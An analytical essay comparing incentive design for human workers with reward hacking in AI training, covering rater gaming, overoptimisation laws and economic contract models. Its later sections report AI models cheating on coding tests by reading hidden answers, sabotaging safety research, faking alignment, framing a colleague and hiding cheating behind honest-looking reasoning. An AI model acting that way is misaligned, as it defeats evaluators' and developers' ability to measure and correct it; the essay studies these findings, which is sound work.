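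Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a prompt that required knowledge they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. New instructions then told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. In response to the complaint about expertise, Google said that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help to measure how well its systems work.

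If so, a mistaken rating at Google doesn't feed directly into Gemini through a reward model, but it could still do harm by making a worse version of the system look better. A rater who can't follow a proof can truthfully report that it is neatly laid out, but that report is useful only if Google keeps it separate from judgements about whether the proof is right.

### Checking the raters

An obvious remedy is for an expert to repeat some of the comparisons, as the technicians did with the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. Liu and colleagues show why this works poorly when the answers are close. If p is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and q the chance that the expert does, they agree with probability

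½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

When p and q are both 60 per cent, a perfectly careful rater agrees with the expert 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone tossing a coin.

The researchers calculated how many checks a company would need to distinguish a fully careful rater from one who is careful on, say, 80 per cent of comparisons. On three of four real datasets, it needed 100 to 500 checks to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level, even with an ideal expert. On the fourth, where most comparisons had a clear winner, it needed far fewer. A rater might make 1,000 comparisons a week. A company that could pay experts to repeat several hundred of them could have the experts do the rating instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

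They propose instead giving the rater some of the same comparisons twice. A careful rater should usually repeat her choice, whatever her taste, while someone picking at random will repeat it half the time. If careful raters match themselves 99 per cent of the time, a rater who is careful on 80 per cent of comparisons and picks at random on the rest will match herself 89 per cent of the time. The gap between 99 and 89 is much easier to detect than the one between 52 and 50.

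Repeated questions are a good way to catch raters who choose at random, but they can't detect careless raters who apply the same lazy rule every time. A rater who always picks the longer answer, for example, will be perfectly consistent without reading a word.

### A bonus for passing a test

A company that can check some of a rater's work can pay her a bonus if she does well enough on n checks. A companion paper by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyses this bonus. The rater chooses how much effort to make after learning how the test works. If her effort were fixed, ordinary statistics suggests that the test would quickly become almost infallible as n grows, because luck averages out.

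In their simplest example, each check gives a score equal to the rater's effort plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. She gets the bonus if her average score over n checks reaches a threshold. If her effort exceeds the threshold by m, she misses the bonus only when the errors lower her average by more than m. The probability of that is 1 − Φ(m√n), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If m stays the same, this probability shrinks roughly exponentially as n rises.

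But a longer test also lets her pass safely with a smaller margin, so she saves herself some work. She reduces m until the saving from a little less effort equals the resulting loss in her expected bonus. If the bonus is about 2.5 times the cost of a unit of effort, their formula gives m = √(ln n ÷ n), and the results are:

| Checks (n) | Margin she chooses | Her chance of failing | Chance of failing if she kept a margin of 0.36 |
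|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.7% | less than one in a trillion |

Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the rater's chance of failing by only a little more than half. With n checks, that chance falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n), which is far slower than exponentially. The checks still measure her effort as precisely as before, but the verdict is less reliable than the standard theory predicts because she has chosen a level of effort just above the pass mark, where a pass is hard to tell from a fail.

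The company pays for this unreliability, because a cautious rater will want higher pay if she can do everything it asked and still lose her bonus through bad luck. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that paying in proportion to the share of checks passed works better than a threshold. It shows that the loss then falls in proportion to 1/n, and that no other contract can make it fall faster. Proportional pay also gives raters no threshold to stay just above. But a threshold gives the company firmer control over how much effort it gets.

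Both papers assume that the rater puts the same effort into every comparison. A rater who can recognise the checks will do better by working hard on those and guessing the rest, and the test will then not measure most of her work. The companion paper therefore recommends *golden questions*, which have known answers but look like all the others.

### An experiment with golden questions

Liu and colleagues tested this with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants. Each person did nine comparisons, picking the answer less likely to harm or offend. Two of the nine were checks, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the checks were ordinary-looking golden questions. For the other 45, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular answer.

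| | Passed both checks | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden golden questions: accuracy on the other seven | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Checks with an instruction: accuracy on the other seven | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Raters who passed the hidden checks scored 11 percentage points higher on the remaining questions than those who failed, compared with a gap of 7 points for the obvious checks. The researchers conclude that hidden questions are better at finding good raters. That makes sense, but 11 points is less than one question in seven, and with so few people the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. The instructions may also have distorted the results. One told people to choose an answer that recommended posting hurtful comments about a former partner, so someone who skimmed the prompt but compared the answers sensibly would have failed.

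The experiment offered everyone a bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. It also doesn't separate care from skill, because someone who is good at recognising a harmful answer will do well on both the golden questions and the others, even without trying very hard.

Golden questions are also hard to choose. A fair check needs a question with a certain answer, so the researchers used an existing reward model to find comparisons where it scored one answer far above the other. Raters who learn that the checks are always easy can take care over easy questions and hurry through the hard ones. And if the reward model overrates some kind of answer, a company that uses its scores as the answer key may pay raters to repeat its errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the questions afterwards, which would help if the experts do not simply defer to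 the model.

### Raters who ask an AI

A rater can also save effort by asking another AI system which answer is better. This is gaming, because the rating then lacks the human judgement that the company is paying for. Mercor, a firm that recruits specialists to train AI, requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this. A spokeswoman said the firm had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

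Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, so "some" could mean a handful or thousands. Even the number it caught would be a poor estimate of how many did it, since monitoring software on a work computer won't detect a question typed into a phone.

Golden questions may do little to catch raters who hand their work to an AI system. Liu and colleagues recommend using the comparisons that a reward model is surest about as checks. On most of the datasets they examined, the model matched the human choice on more than 90 per cent of those comparisons. A rater who hands everything to a good AI system would probably pass, and might score higher than a tired rater who read both answers.

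High pay doesn't remove the temptation to rush. Mercor offers dermatologists up to $250 an hour. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by the researcher Julián Posada, who found that Outlier advertises up to $180 for doctors in the United States but only up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. A well-paid rater, like the auditors on higher fees in Gujarat, has more to lose if she is caught. But whether she gains by rushing depends on how her pay changes with time and output, and a specialist may face the same time limits as other raters. A communications expert whom Bianet's *Humans in the machine* calls Victoria said that her client had sharply cut the time for each task, and that she lost the pay for any that ran over.

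### How a rater's error reaches the AI system

Random rating errors mostly weaken the preference a reward model learns, but errors that consistently favour one kind of answer can reverse it. Suppose a short answer is correct, and a longer one contains a mistake that takes several minutes to find. Careful raters choose the short answer 70 per cent of the time. If raters are careful in 60 per cent of comparisons and hurry through the rest, choosing at random, they still choose the short answer 62 per cent of the time. If they instead choose the longer answer whenever they hurry, because it looks more thorough, they choose the short one only 42 per cent of the time. The reward model then learns to score the faulty answer higher, and training pushes the AI system towards long answers.

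Raters can reward flattery even when they aren't rushed. Suppose a user asks whether his business plan is sound. One answer praises it, and the other points out that he forgot to allow for tax. A careful, well-paid rater may prefer the praise because it is kinder, or because she hasn't thought of tax either. More time might help her notice the omission, and an accountant would probably see it at once. A bonus for agreeing with other raters would make things worse if most of them had missed it too.

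Raters also make errors because they lack training, not because of how they are paid. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87 per cent of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they were not adequately trained. Raters can also disagree without either being wrong. Liu and colleagues consider some comparisons too uncertain to use as checks, including a choice between a numbered list and a paragraph of tips for attending a seminar. A company that counts the minority's choice as a mistake will overestimate how careless its raters are, and may respond with checks that teach them to conform.

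A company could measure how much of the error comes from pay by giving raters the same comparisons under randomly assigned time limits and pay schemes, then having specialists check the answers with no time limit. If raters with more time chose long, faulty answers less often, haste would be part of the cause. If they kept choosing flattering answers, the company would need different instructions or raters who knew more about the subject.

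## AI systems trained on a measured reward

Once a reward model has learned the raters' preferences, including their mistakes, a developer can use it for *reinforcement learning*. The AI system writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the system to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The program then repeats this process with other prompts.

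The scores can also come from another AI system or from an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that every source of scores leaves something out. A reward model reduces many human judgements to one number, and an AI judge passes on its own blind spots. An automatic check is objective but narrow, so it can give a sound proof and an invented one the same mark if both reach the same answer.

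Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, because the score is the program's only information about what the designer meant. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a task in which the system had to repair a software fault. In some attempts, it looked up a published version that already contained the repair. The tests passed, so training could reinforce looking up repairs instead of finding faults.

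An employee who discovers a trick like this may decide that it isn't worth the risk. In training, nothing counts against a high score unless the designers add it. Many subtract a penalty for moving away from the system's starting behaviour, so that training seeks the highest value of

average score − β × distance from the starting behaviour

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two systems spread their probability over the possible answers. The expression is highest when each answer's probability equals its starting probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. Therefore, 1/β works like the incentive strength in a pay scheme.

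Suppose honest attempts at a hard task always fail and score 0, while a trick that the system tries once in a thousand attempts scores 1. If 1/β is 1, ideal training raises the trick's share of attempts to 0.3 per cent. If 1/β is 5, the share is 13 per cent, and if it is 10, the share is 96 per cent. If honest attempts also scored 1, training would favour both equally, and the trick's share would stay at one in a thousand. Tricks should therefore spread most on tasks that the system can't yet do properly.

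### A definition of reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy is *hackable* if switching from one *policy* (a rule for how the agent behaves) to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean:

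| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen |

The first proxy ignores the kitchen but is still safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. It is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time then scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1.

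Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose among its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does or gives every policy the same score. As in Baker's model, the goal and the proxy can be drawn as two arrows. Unless the arrows point in the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy score while making the agent do worse on the goal.

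The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if a harmful switch exists, even if training would never make it. The line count that yielded a tenth of the ideal surplus and the better proxy that yielded 90 per cent would both count as hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead uses a starting policy as the baseline. The proxy must track the goal under that policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the goal than the starting policy. This definition is more useful to a developer because it separates training that falls short of the ideal from training that does damage.

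### How far quality rises before it falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage from optimizing AI answers for a proxy reward. Having people judge answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on the large model's judgments, optimized answers to score well on a smaller model, and tracked the gold score throughout.

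They used two methods. *Best-of-n* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the system itself. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting behaviour, the gold scores closely followed these curves:

- best-of-n: gold = d(a − cd)
- reinforcement learning: gold = d(a − c ln d)

Here a and c are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Under best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2c), and answer quality returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times that method's peak distance. The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve with n up to 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000.

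The first curve has the same shape as the surplus in Baker's model, but for a different reason. The answers themselves get worse while their proxy score still rises, whereas in Baker's model the work kept getting more valuable but its cost grew faster.

Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the fall in quality by itself. If a score equals true quality plus unrelated noise, and both vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point above average in true quality. Picking high-scoring answers then improves quality less than the scores suggest, but it doesn't lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline needs another cause or an unusual kind of noise. One possible cause is that training produces kinds of answers on which the proxy is badly wrong.

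Larger reward models and more data gave better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger AI system gained less from the training, but its quality peaked at about the same distance. This goes against the idea that a more capable system always exploits a fixed proxy more, though the experiment compared only two sizes of system. The experiment also can't detect mistakes that human judges would make, because no person judged the answers.

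Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since added the effect of the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL distance that training may cover, they find that the best attainable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Once K exceeds ln M, the data can't support any more improvement, so further training brings only risk. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises this limit slowly. In this rough form of the law, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion of them. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well, but those experiments also used a large reward model as the judge. The formula describes the best possible result from the data, so it levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves fall.

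### A test that cheating made unreadable

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

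METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about tests or answers that were meant to be hidden. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
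|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The first figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The last is surely too high as a measure of programming skill. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other results, it thinks the model's software skills are not far beyond those of its best rivals.

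This is a clear case of a measure that no longer tracked what it was meant to, but it does not show why the model cheated. METR tested a finished model without varying its training, and notes that the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

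### From cheating on tests to worse behaviour elsewhere

Researchers have to train models themselves to show that a reward causes cheating and that cheating has further effects, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2025. According to the summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, the team gave models information about ways to cheat and then trained them on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the cheats worked. The models learned to cheat and then behaved worse in tests unrelated to coding scores, for example by sabotaging AI safety research or pretending to accept their developers' aims.

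Outsiders couldn't check this directly, because Anthropic's models and training methods are private. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four openly available models. They described the loopholes to the models and told the models not to use them. All four learned to use the loopholes anyway under most training settings.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In four of the worst runs, the overall misbehaviour score was between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent. On one test, which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague for breaking the rules, the rate ranged from 4 to 27 per cent. Most models misbehaved more on that test and one other than did models trained in the same way with the loopholes closed, but the largest model hardly differed. When the researchers taught the models about the loopholes through invented documents instead of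 instructions, two of the four never learned to cheat, while another model framed the colleague 65 per cent of the time in one run.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in a different model. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so an honest solution could not pass. Misbehaviour rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. Models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed also misbehaved less than those that learned to cheat.

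How the training instructions describe cheating also seems to matter. When they described it as acceptable, the model still cheated, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no such benefit, so this may depend on the model. If the benefit is real, the damage to behaviour comes from training a system to do something that its earlier training linked with bad conduct, rather than from cheating itself.

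In a follow-up at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew were open to cheating. The trained model broke serious rules in simulations to get a high score, which the original model had never done. When no score was in view, it appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research. That differs from the 2025 result and suggests that cheating can spread in more than one way. Anthropic left the loopholes open on purpose, so the experiment shows what a careless developer might produce rather than how Anthropic's ordinary models behave.

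The economic models leave out this kind of harm. In those models, a bonus changes the programmer's incentives but not her tastes, so she stops padding her code when the bonus ends. Training changes the AI system itself, so the new behaviour can appear even where nobody is giving a reward.

### The multitasking model applied to AI

Economists' ideas about incomplete contracts reached this field some years ago. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with treating a reward model as a contract that can't cover everything. Wang and Huang go further and adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitasking model. They assume that:

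- good work has N separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity
- the evaluation covers only K of them, where K is less than N
- the system responds to the evaluation
- it has a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, to divide among the qualities
- more effort on a quality improves it, but by less and less.

Let w be the true value of a quality and r the weight it gets in the evaluation. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the true goal, drives the system's behaviour. The system then acts as if a measured quality were worth λr + (1 − λ)w, and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. Dividing by w gives the *distortion index*:

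- measured quality: D = λr/w + (1 − λ)
- unmeasured quality: D = 1 − λ

The proof relies on the system having a fixed budget of effort. The system moves effort between qualities until a little more would gain it the same amount on any of them. Compared with the ideal, the evaluation adds weight only to the measured qualities, so the system shifts effort towards them. Because the ideal division of effort is unique, any other division produces less value.

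Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, the evaluation gives the measured one its correct weight, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, each would get half the effort. If λ is 0.1, the unmeasured quality gets 45 per cent of the effort and the work loses 0.1 per cent of its value. If λ is 0.5, the unmeasured quality gets 20 per cent and the loss is 5 per cent. If λ is 0.9, the unmeasured quality gets 1 per cent and the loss is 23 per cent.

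The theorem shows that some loss exists, but not whether that loss is trivial or serious. Anyone who accepts that an incomplete measure partly drives the system has already accepted most of the result. The theorem compares the trained system with an ideal one, not with the same system before training. If training also made the system more capable, it could be distorted in this sense and still be better on every quality than it was before.

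Wang and Huang call their index computable because developers can inspect a reward model to find r, which describes what raises its score. Developers would still have to get w, the true value of each quality, from experts or users, and estimate λ by comparing behaviour with and without an evaluation.

According to the paper, qualities with a higher index get more effort if all the qualities respond to effort in the same way, but this holds only if they are also equally valuable. Suppose λ is 0.5, safety is worth 10 and unmeasured, and neat formatting is worth 1 but rewarded as if it were worth 3. The system then acts as if safety were worth 5 and formatting 2, so safety gets more effort even though its index is 0.5 and formatting's is 2. The index is a better guide to which qualities get less effort than is ideal, provided the indexes are compared with each other. A quality with an index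 slightly below 1 can still get too much effort if the other qualities' indexes are lower.

### Does distortion grow with the number of tools?

AI systems increasingly use tools such as web search or a program that runs code. Wang and Huang argue that every tool adds a quality to check, and so does every pair of tools that work together. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. This conclusion follows from the assumptions, although the number of qualities depends on how finely one divides them.

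They then cite their main theorem to claim that distortion rises as coverage falls. But the theorem shows only that distortion exists, and in their model it need not rise as coverage falls. If the evaluation covered nothing, every quality would have the same index of 1 − λ, and the system would divide its effort perfectly. The table extends the square-root example to many equally valuable qualities, with λ at 0.5. In the middle column, each measured quality keeps its correct weight. In the last column, the total weight stays the same, so each measured quality gets more weight when the evaluation covers fewer of them.

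| Share of qualities measured | Loss if each keeps its correct weight | Loss if the total weight is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 6% | 18% |
| One tenth | 3.5% | 45% |
| One hundredth | 0.5% | 80% |

The claim fails in the middle column and holds in the last. The last column may be more realistic, because a training score can shape behavior just as strongly when it measures little as when it measures a lot. So Wang and Huang's claim about tools may well be right, but it depends on an assumption missing from their proof.

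They also consider the objection that one overall score could judge the whole job. They answer that a single number gives the system only one direction in which to improve. But the goal in their model, the total value of the work, is also a single number. A score that gave every quality its true weight would cause no distortion, but nobody has such a score.

The paper proposes testing whether giving the same model more tools worsens the qualities that the evaluation doesn't cover, but it reports no such experiment.

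Wang and Huang present their account of more capable systems as a conjecture. Below some level of ability, a system would only shift effort towards what the evaluation covers. Above that level, it would spend part of its effort making its work harder to evaluate, and greater ability could then leave the designer worse off. They name the two stages after Goodhart and Campbell. They assume that evaluation covers less as a system becomes more capable, which is plausible if the evaluators stay the same, but developers can improve the evaluators too.

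### Workers and AI systems

People neglect unrewarded work partly because rewarded work tires them. An AI system doesn't tire, though its computing costs money. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) treats tokens as an AI agent's effort and finds that the agent spends none if its share of the reward is too small. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) also includes a cost of effort, and states that its parameters for an agent's outlook do not represent feelings. Researchers chose the cost in both cases. During training, a long answer lowers the system's reward only if the designer includes a penalty for length. The absence of fatigue is well established, but its effect on distortion is a matter of argument. It removes one reason to neglect unmeasured work, but it also means that a system won't give up on a trick because it is too much trouble, as a person might.

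The evidence that professional norms restrain workers is mixed, though people often cite such norms as a difference between workers and machines. Gujarat's auditors had degrees and certificates and still falsified their readings, and New York's teachers inflated scores because of a shared norm of kindness. AI systems can also start out with something that works like a norm. The model that Qi and colleagues used had never made an unauthorised attack before they trained it. Their experiment and one by Golechha and colleagues show that training on a score can overcome such restraint. Nobody has measured whether a bonus weakens a person's norms more slowly than this training weakens a model's restraint.

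Fear of dismissal is another difference between workers and AI systems that has been argued but not shown. It makes some workers careful, but it made the new engineer at Microsoft waste tokens. A developer can withdraw or retrain an AI system, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* represents this by assuming that the agent values continuing to operate. Qi and colleagues looked for signs of self-preservation in the AI systems they studied and found none.

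Training can make a loophole common quickly. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the runs that learned to cheat were doing so in nearly every attempt after 24 rounds of training. The researchers had told the model about the loopholes, so this measures only how fast a system adopts them. Systems probably also discover loopholes faster than people do, because they can make thousands of attempts in the time a worker needs for one, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

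Copies of an AI system share its flaws because they run the same software, whereas workers on the same bonus scheme differ in skill and conscience, and some will refuse to cheat. It is not established that shared flaws do more harm overall, since many workers can also learn the same trick from each other, and a developer who finds a fault in one copy can replace them all.

AI developers can inspect and retrain their systems, which is their best-documented advantage over employers. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes 305 repairs to training tasks and related software, across 114 collections, during a single training run. The developers had checked the tasks beforehand, but they found many of the faults only once systems were being trained to score well on them.

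Inspection can still miss cheating. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model cheated while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar behaviour. METR said it might worry more about a later model that visibly cheated much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

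## Incentive designs that have been tried or proposed

An employer or developer who can't measure the goal can still change how strong a reward is, what it is based on, when it is given and who judges the work. Most remedies used with people have a counterpart in AI training, though some work for a different reason there or don't work at all.

### Weaker incentives

The simplest remedy is to pay less for the proxy, or nothing. This removes the gain from padding and the reason to neglect unmeasured work, which is why a flat wage does best in some of Holmstrom and Milgrom's cases. It also loses any useful work the reward would have encouraged. The flat-wage workers in Fujian made fewer mistakes per unit without the bonus, but they also produced about a quarter fewer units. Employees may also still worry about a proxy that doesn't affect their pay, as Amazon's did about token counts that the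 company had promised not to use in their reviews.

A flat wage has no direct equivalent in AI training, because a system that gets the same score for everything learns nothing. The nearest equivalent is a penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour. According to *Correlated Proxies*, this helps because designers usually choose a proxy that works for the behaviour they have seen, and it stops working when training produces behaviour they haven't seen. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. When humans drive, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, but cars trained only on average speed blocked the slip roads, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them hardly moved.

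Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the goal under the starting policy. Let P and G be the changes in the proxy and the goal, each measured in standard deviations under that policy, and let D be how far behaviour has moved. The paper proves that

G ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) × D)) ÷ r

Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 0.4. If D is 0.25, the goal must have improved by at least 0.125. If D is 1, the goal could have fallen by as much as 0.25. A developer can therefore rule out harm without measuring the goal during training, but needs to measure it some under the starting policy to estimate r.

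The distance D compares the situations that the system ends up in, whereas the usual KL penalty compares its choices one at a time. A controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin each time stays close to its starting choices while the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. D also penalises rare behaviour more heavily. An action that has become a thousand times as common counts for about 7 under KL and about 1,000 under D, which uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence.

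The table shows the results of three simulations, rescaled so that the starting policy scores 0 and a system trained directly on the goal scores 100.

| Simulation | No limit | Usual KL limit | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −4,100 | 70 | 84 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −180 | 1 | 11 |
| Blood glucose | −1,800 | −3 | 86 |

Both limits prevented the disasters in the first column. The new limit did much better on blood glucose, but in the pandemic simulation it still prevented most of the possible improvement, presumably because good policies lay far from the starting one. For chatbot answers, where the two ways of comparing behaviour are equivalent, the χ² limit had only a small advantage. The figures also overstate how well every method with a limit would work in practice, because the researchers report the best setting for each, judged by the true goal, and a developer with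 only a proxy could not choose settings that way.

Limiting how far training can change a model's behaviour also preserves the model's original faults. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* describes a hypothetical model that answers political questions with a left-leaning response 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. A user values the neutral response at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. With a moderate limit, training on those values raises the neutral share to only 23 per cent. If the developer exaggerates the difference by scoring the neutral response 3 and the left-leaning one 0, the neutral share rises to 69 per cent.

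The paper proves that, when scores must lie between 0 and some maximum, the best scheme gives the maximum to every response above a threshold and 0 to those below it. This differs from a sales quota because the threshold is set separately for each prompt and the maximum limits how far behaviour can move. But the proof assumes the user's values are known. In practice they come from a reward model, and exaggerating the differences between its scores also exaggerates its errors.

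### More measures

Another remedy is to measure more of what matters. A software firm that pays by lines of code might also base pay on fault reports and customer ratings, so that programmers gain less from padding their code. In Baker's model, this aligns the proxy more closely with the goal. Managers often call such a set of measures a scorecard.

Each new measure is still a proxy, however, and people can respond to it separately. The *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools combined reputation, selectivity, graduates' employment and faculty resources, using published weights. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, report that schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score and created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure. A smaller intake may also change what a school teaches and whom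 it serves, which none of the four measures was designed to capture.

AI developers add measures in a similar way. They score accuracy and safety separately, grade each step of a solution, or give the judge a list of criteria called a rubric. Wang and colleagues describe models that had to draw a box around an object in an image. Some shrank the box to a single pixel or stretched it over the whole image, because the scoring rule counted both as hits. One group of researchers closed this loophole by adding a penalty for the size of the box. Most scorecards grow this way, as people notice loopholes and add measures to close them.

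Several checks can catch false claims that one would miss. If three independent checks each detect 60 per cent of them, only 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, escape all three. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* uses this calculation to recommend many checks over a single score. But if all three checks rely on the same log file, they are not independent. A system that falsifies the log may pass all of them, and 40 per cent of false claims could still get through. The calculation also leaves out work that no check examines. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw more effort away from that work, however many tasks the firm measures.

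### Unpredictable measures

A student who doesn't know the exam questions has to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham made this argument for civil service examinations in 1830, and Bevan and Hood applied it in 2004 to English hospitals, which knew which indicators would decide their ratings. Ederer and colleagues worked out when the argument holds.

In their model, an agent has two tasks and finds one slightly easier, but the principal doesn't know which. Suppose the agent has ten hours, produces 1.1 units an hour on task A and 1 unit an hour on task B, and earns £10 a unit on either. She will spend all ten hours on A and earn £110, even if the principal needs both tasks done. Now suppose the principal waits until the work is finished, then tosses a coin to decide which task to pay for, at £20 a unit, and pays nothing for the other. If the agent does only A, she earns £220 or nothing.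 If she splits her time equally, she earns either £110 or £100. Splitting costs her £5 on average and removes nearly all the risk, so a cautious person will do it.

People want higher pay for bearing the risk that this uncertainty creates. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme is better if the principal already knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to balance her work, or if the principal has little need for balance. Opaque schemes do best when the agent has only a slight preference between the tasks, or when she strongly dislikes risk and the measures contain little random error. In those cases the principal can do almost as well as one who knows the agent's preference. Ederer and colleagues derived these results from a model and didn't test them on people. Hospitals and law schools might respond to secret weights by lobbying to discover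 them.

The coin toss would probably fail in AI training. Basic training maximises the average score and doesn't penalise variation in it, so tossing a coin between two sets of task weights has the same effect as using their average every time. The system would still do only the easier task.

Random checks can still work by making cheating unprofitable on average. If checks catch one false claim in five, a penalty of more than four times the gain is enough. Developers also keep some tests out of training, called *held-out tests*. These reveal when a system has learned to pass the training tests without learning to do the job, for instance by writing the expected answers into its program. But a developer who tries fifty versions and releases the one with the best held-out score is now optimizing for those tests too. The tests also have to stay hidden, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol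 shows that this is difficult.

### Judgement instead of a formula

A manager who watches people work can notice padding that no formula detects. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, analysed bonuses based on such judgement. In their model, the firm and the employee can both see how good the work was, but a court can't verify it. The firm can therefore refuse to pay a bonus that the employee has earned. It keeps its word only if its employees' trust is worth more than the money it would save, so that

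bonus ≤ (yearly profit with trust − yearly profit without it) ÷ interest rate

If trust adds £3,000 a year to a firm's profit and the interest rate is 10 per cent, trust is worth £30,000, so employees can believe a promise of a £20,000 bonus. If the firm then discovers a better formula for measuring performance, it could fall back on that formula after breaking its promise. Trust might then add only £1,500 a year and be worth £15,000. Employees would have reason to doubt the £20,000 promise, and the better formula might cause a useful bonus scheme to collapse. In other cases, a formula and a discretionary bonus work best together, because a manager can use the bonus to correct for the formula's distortions.

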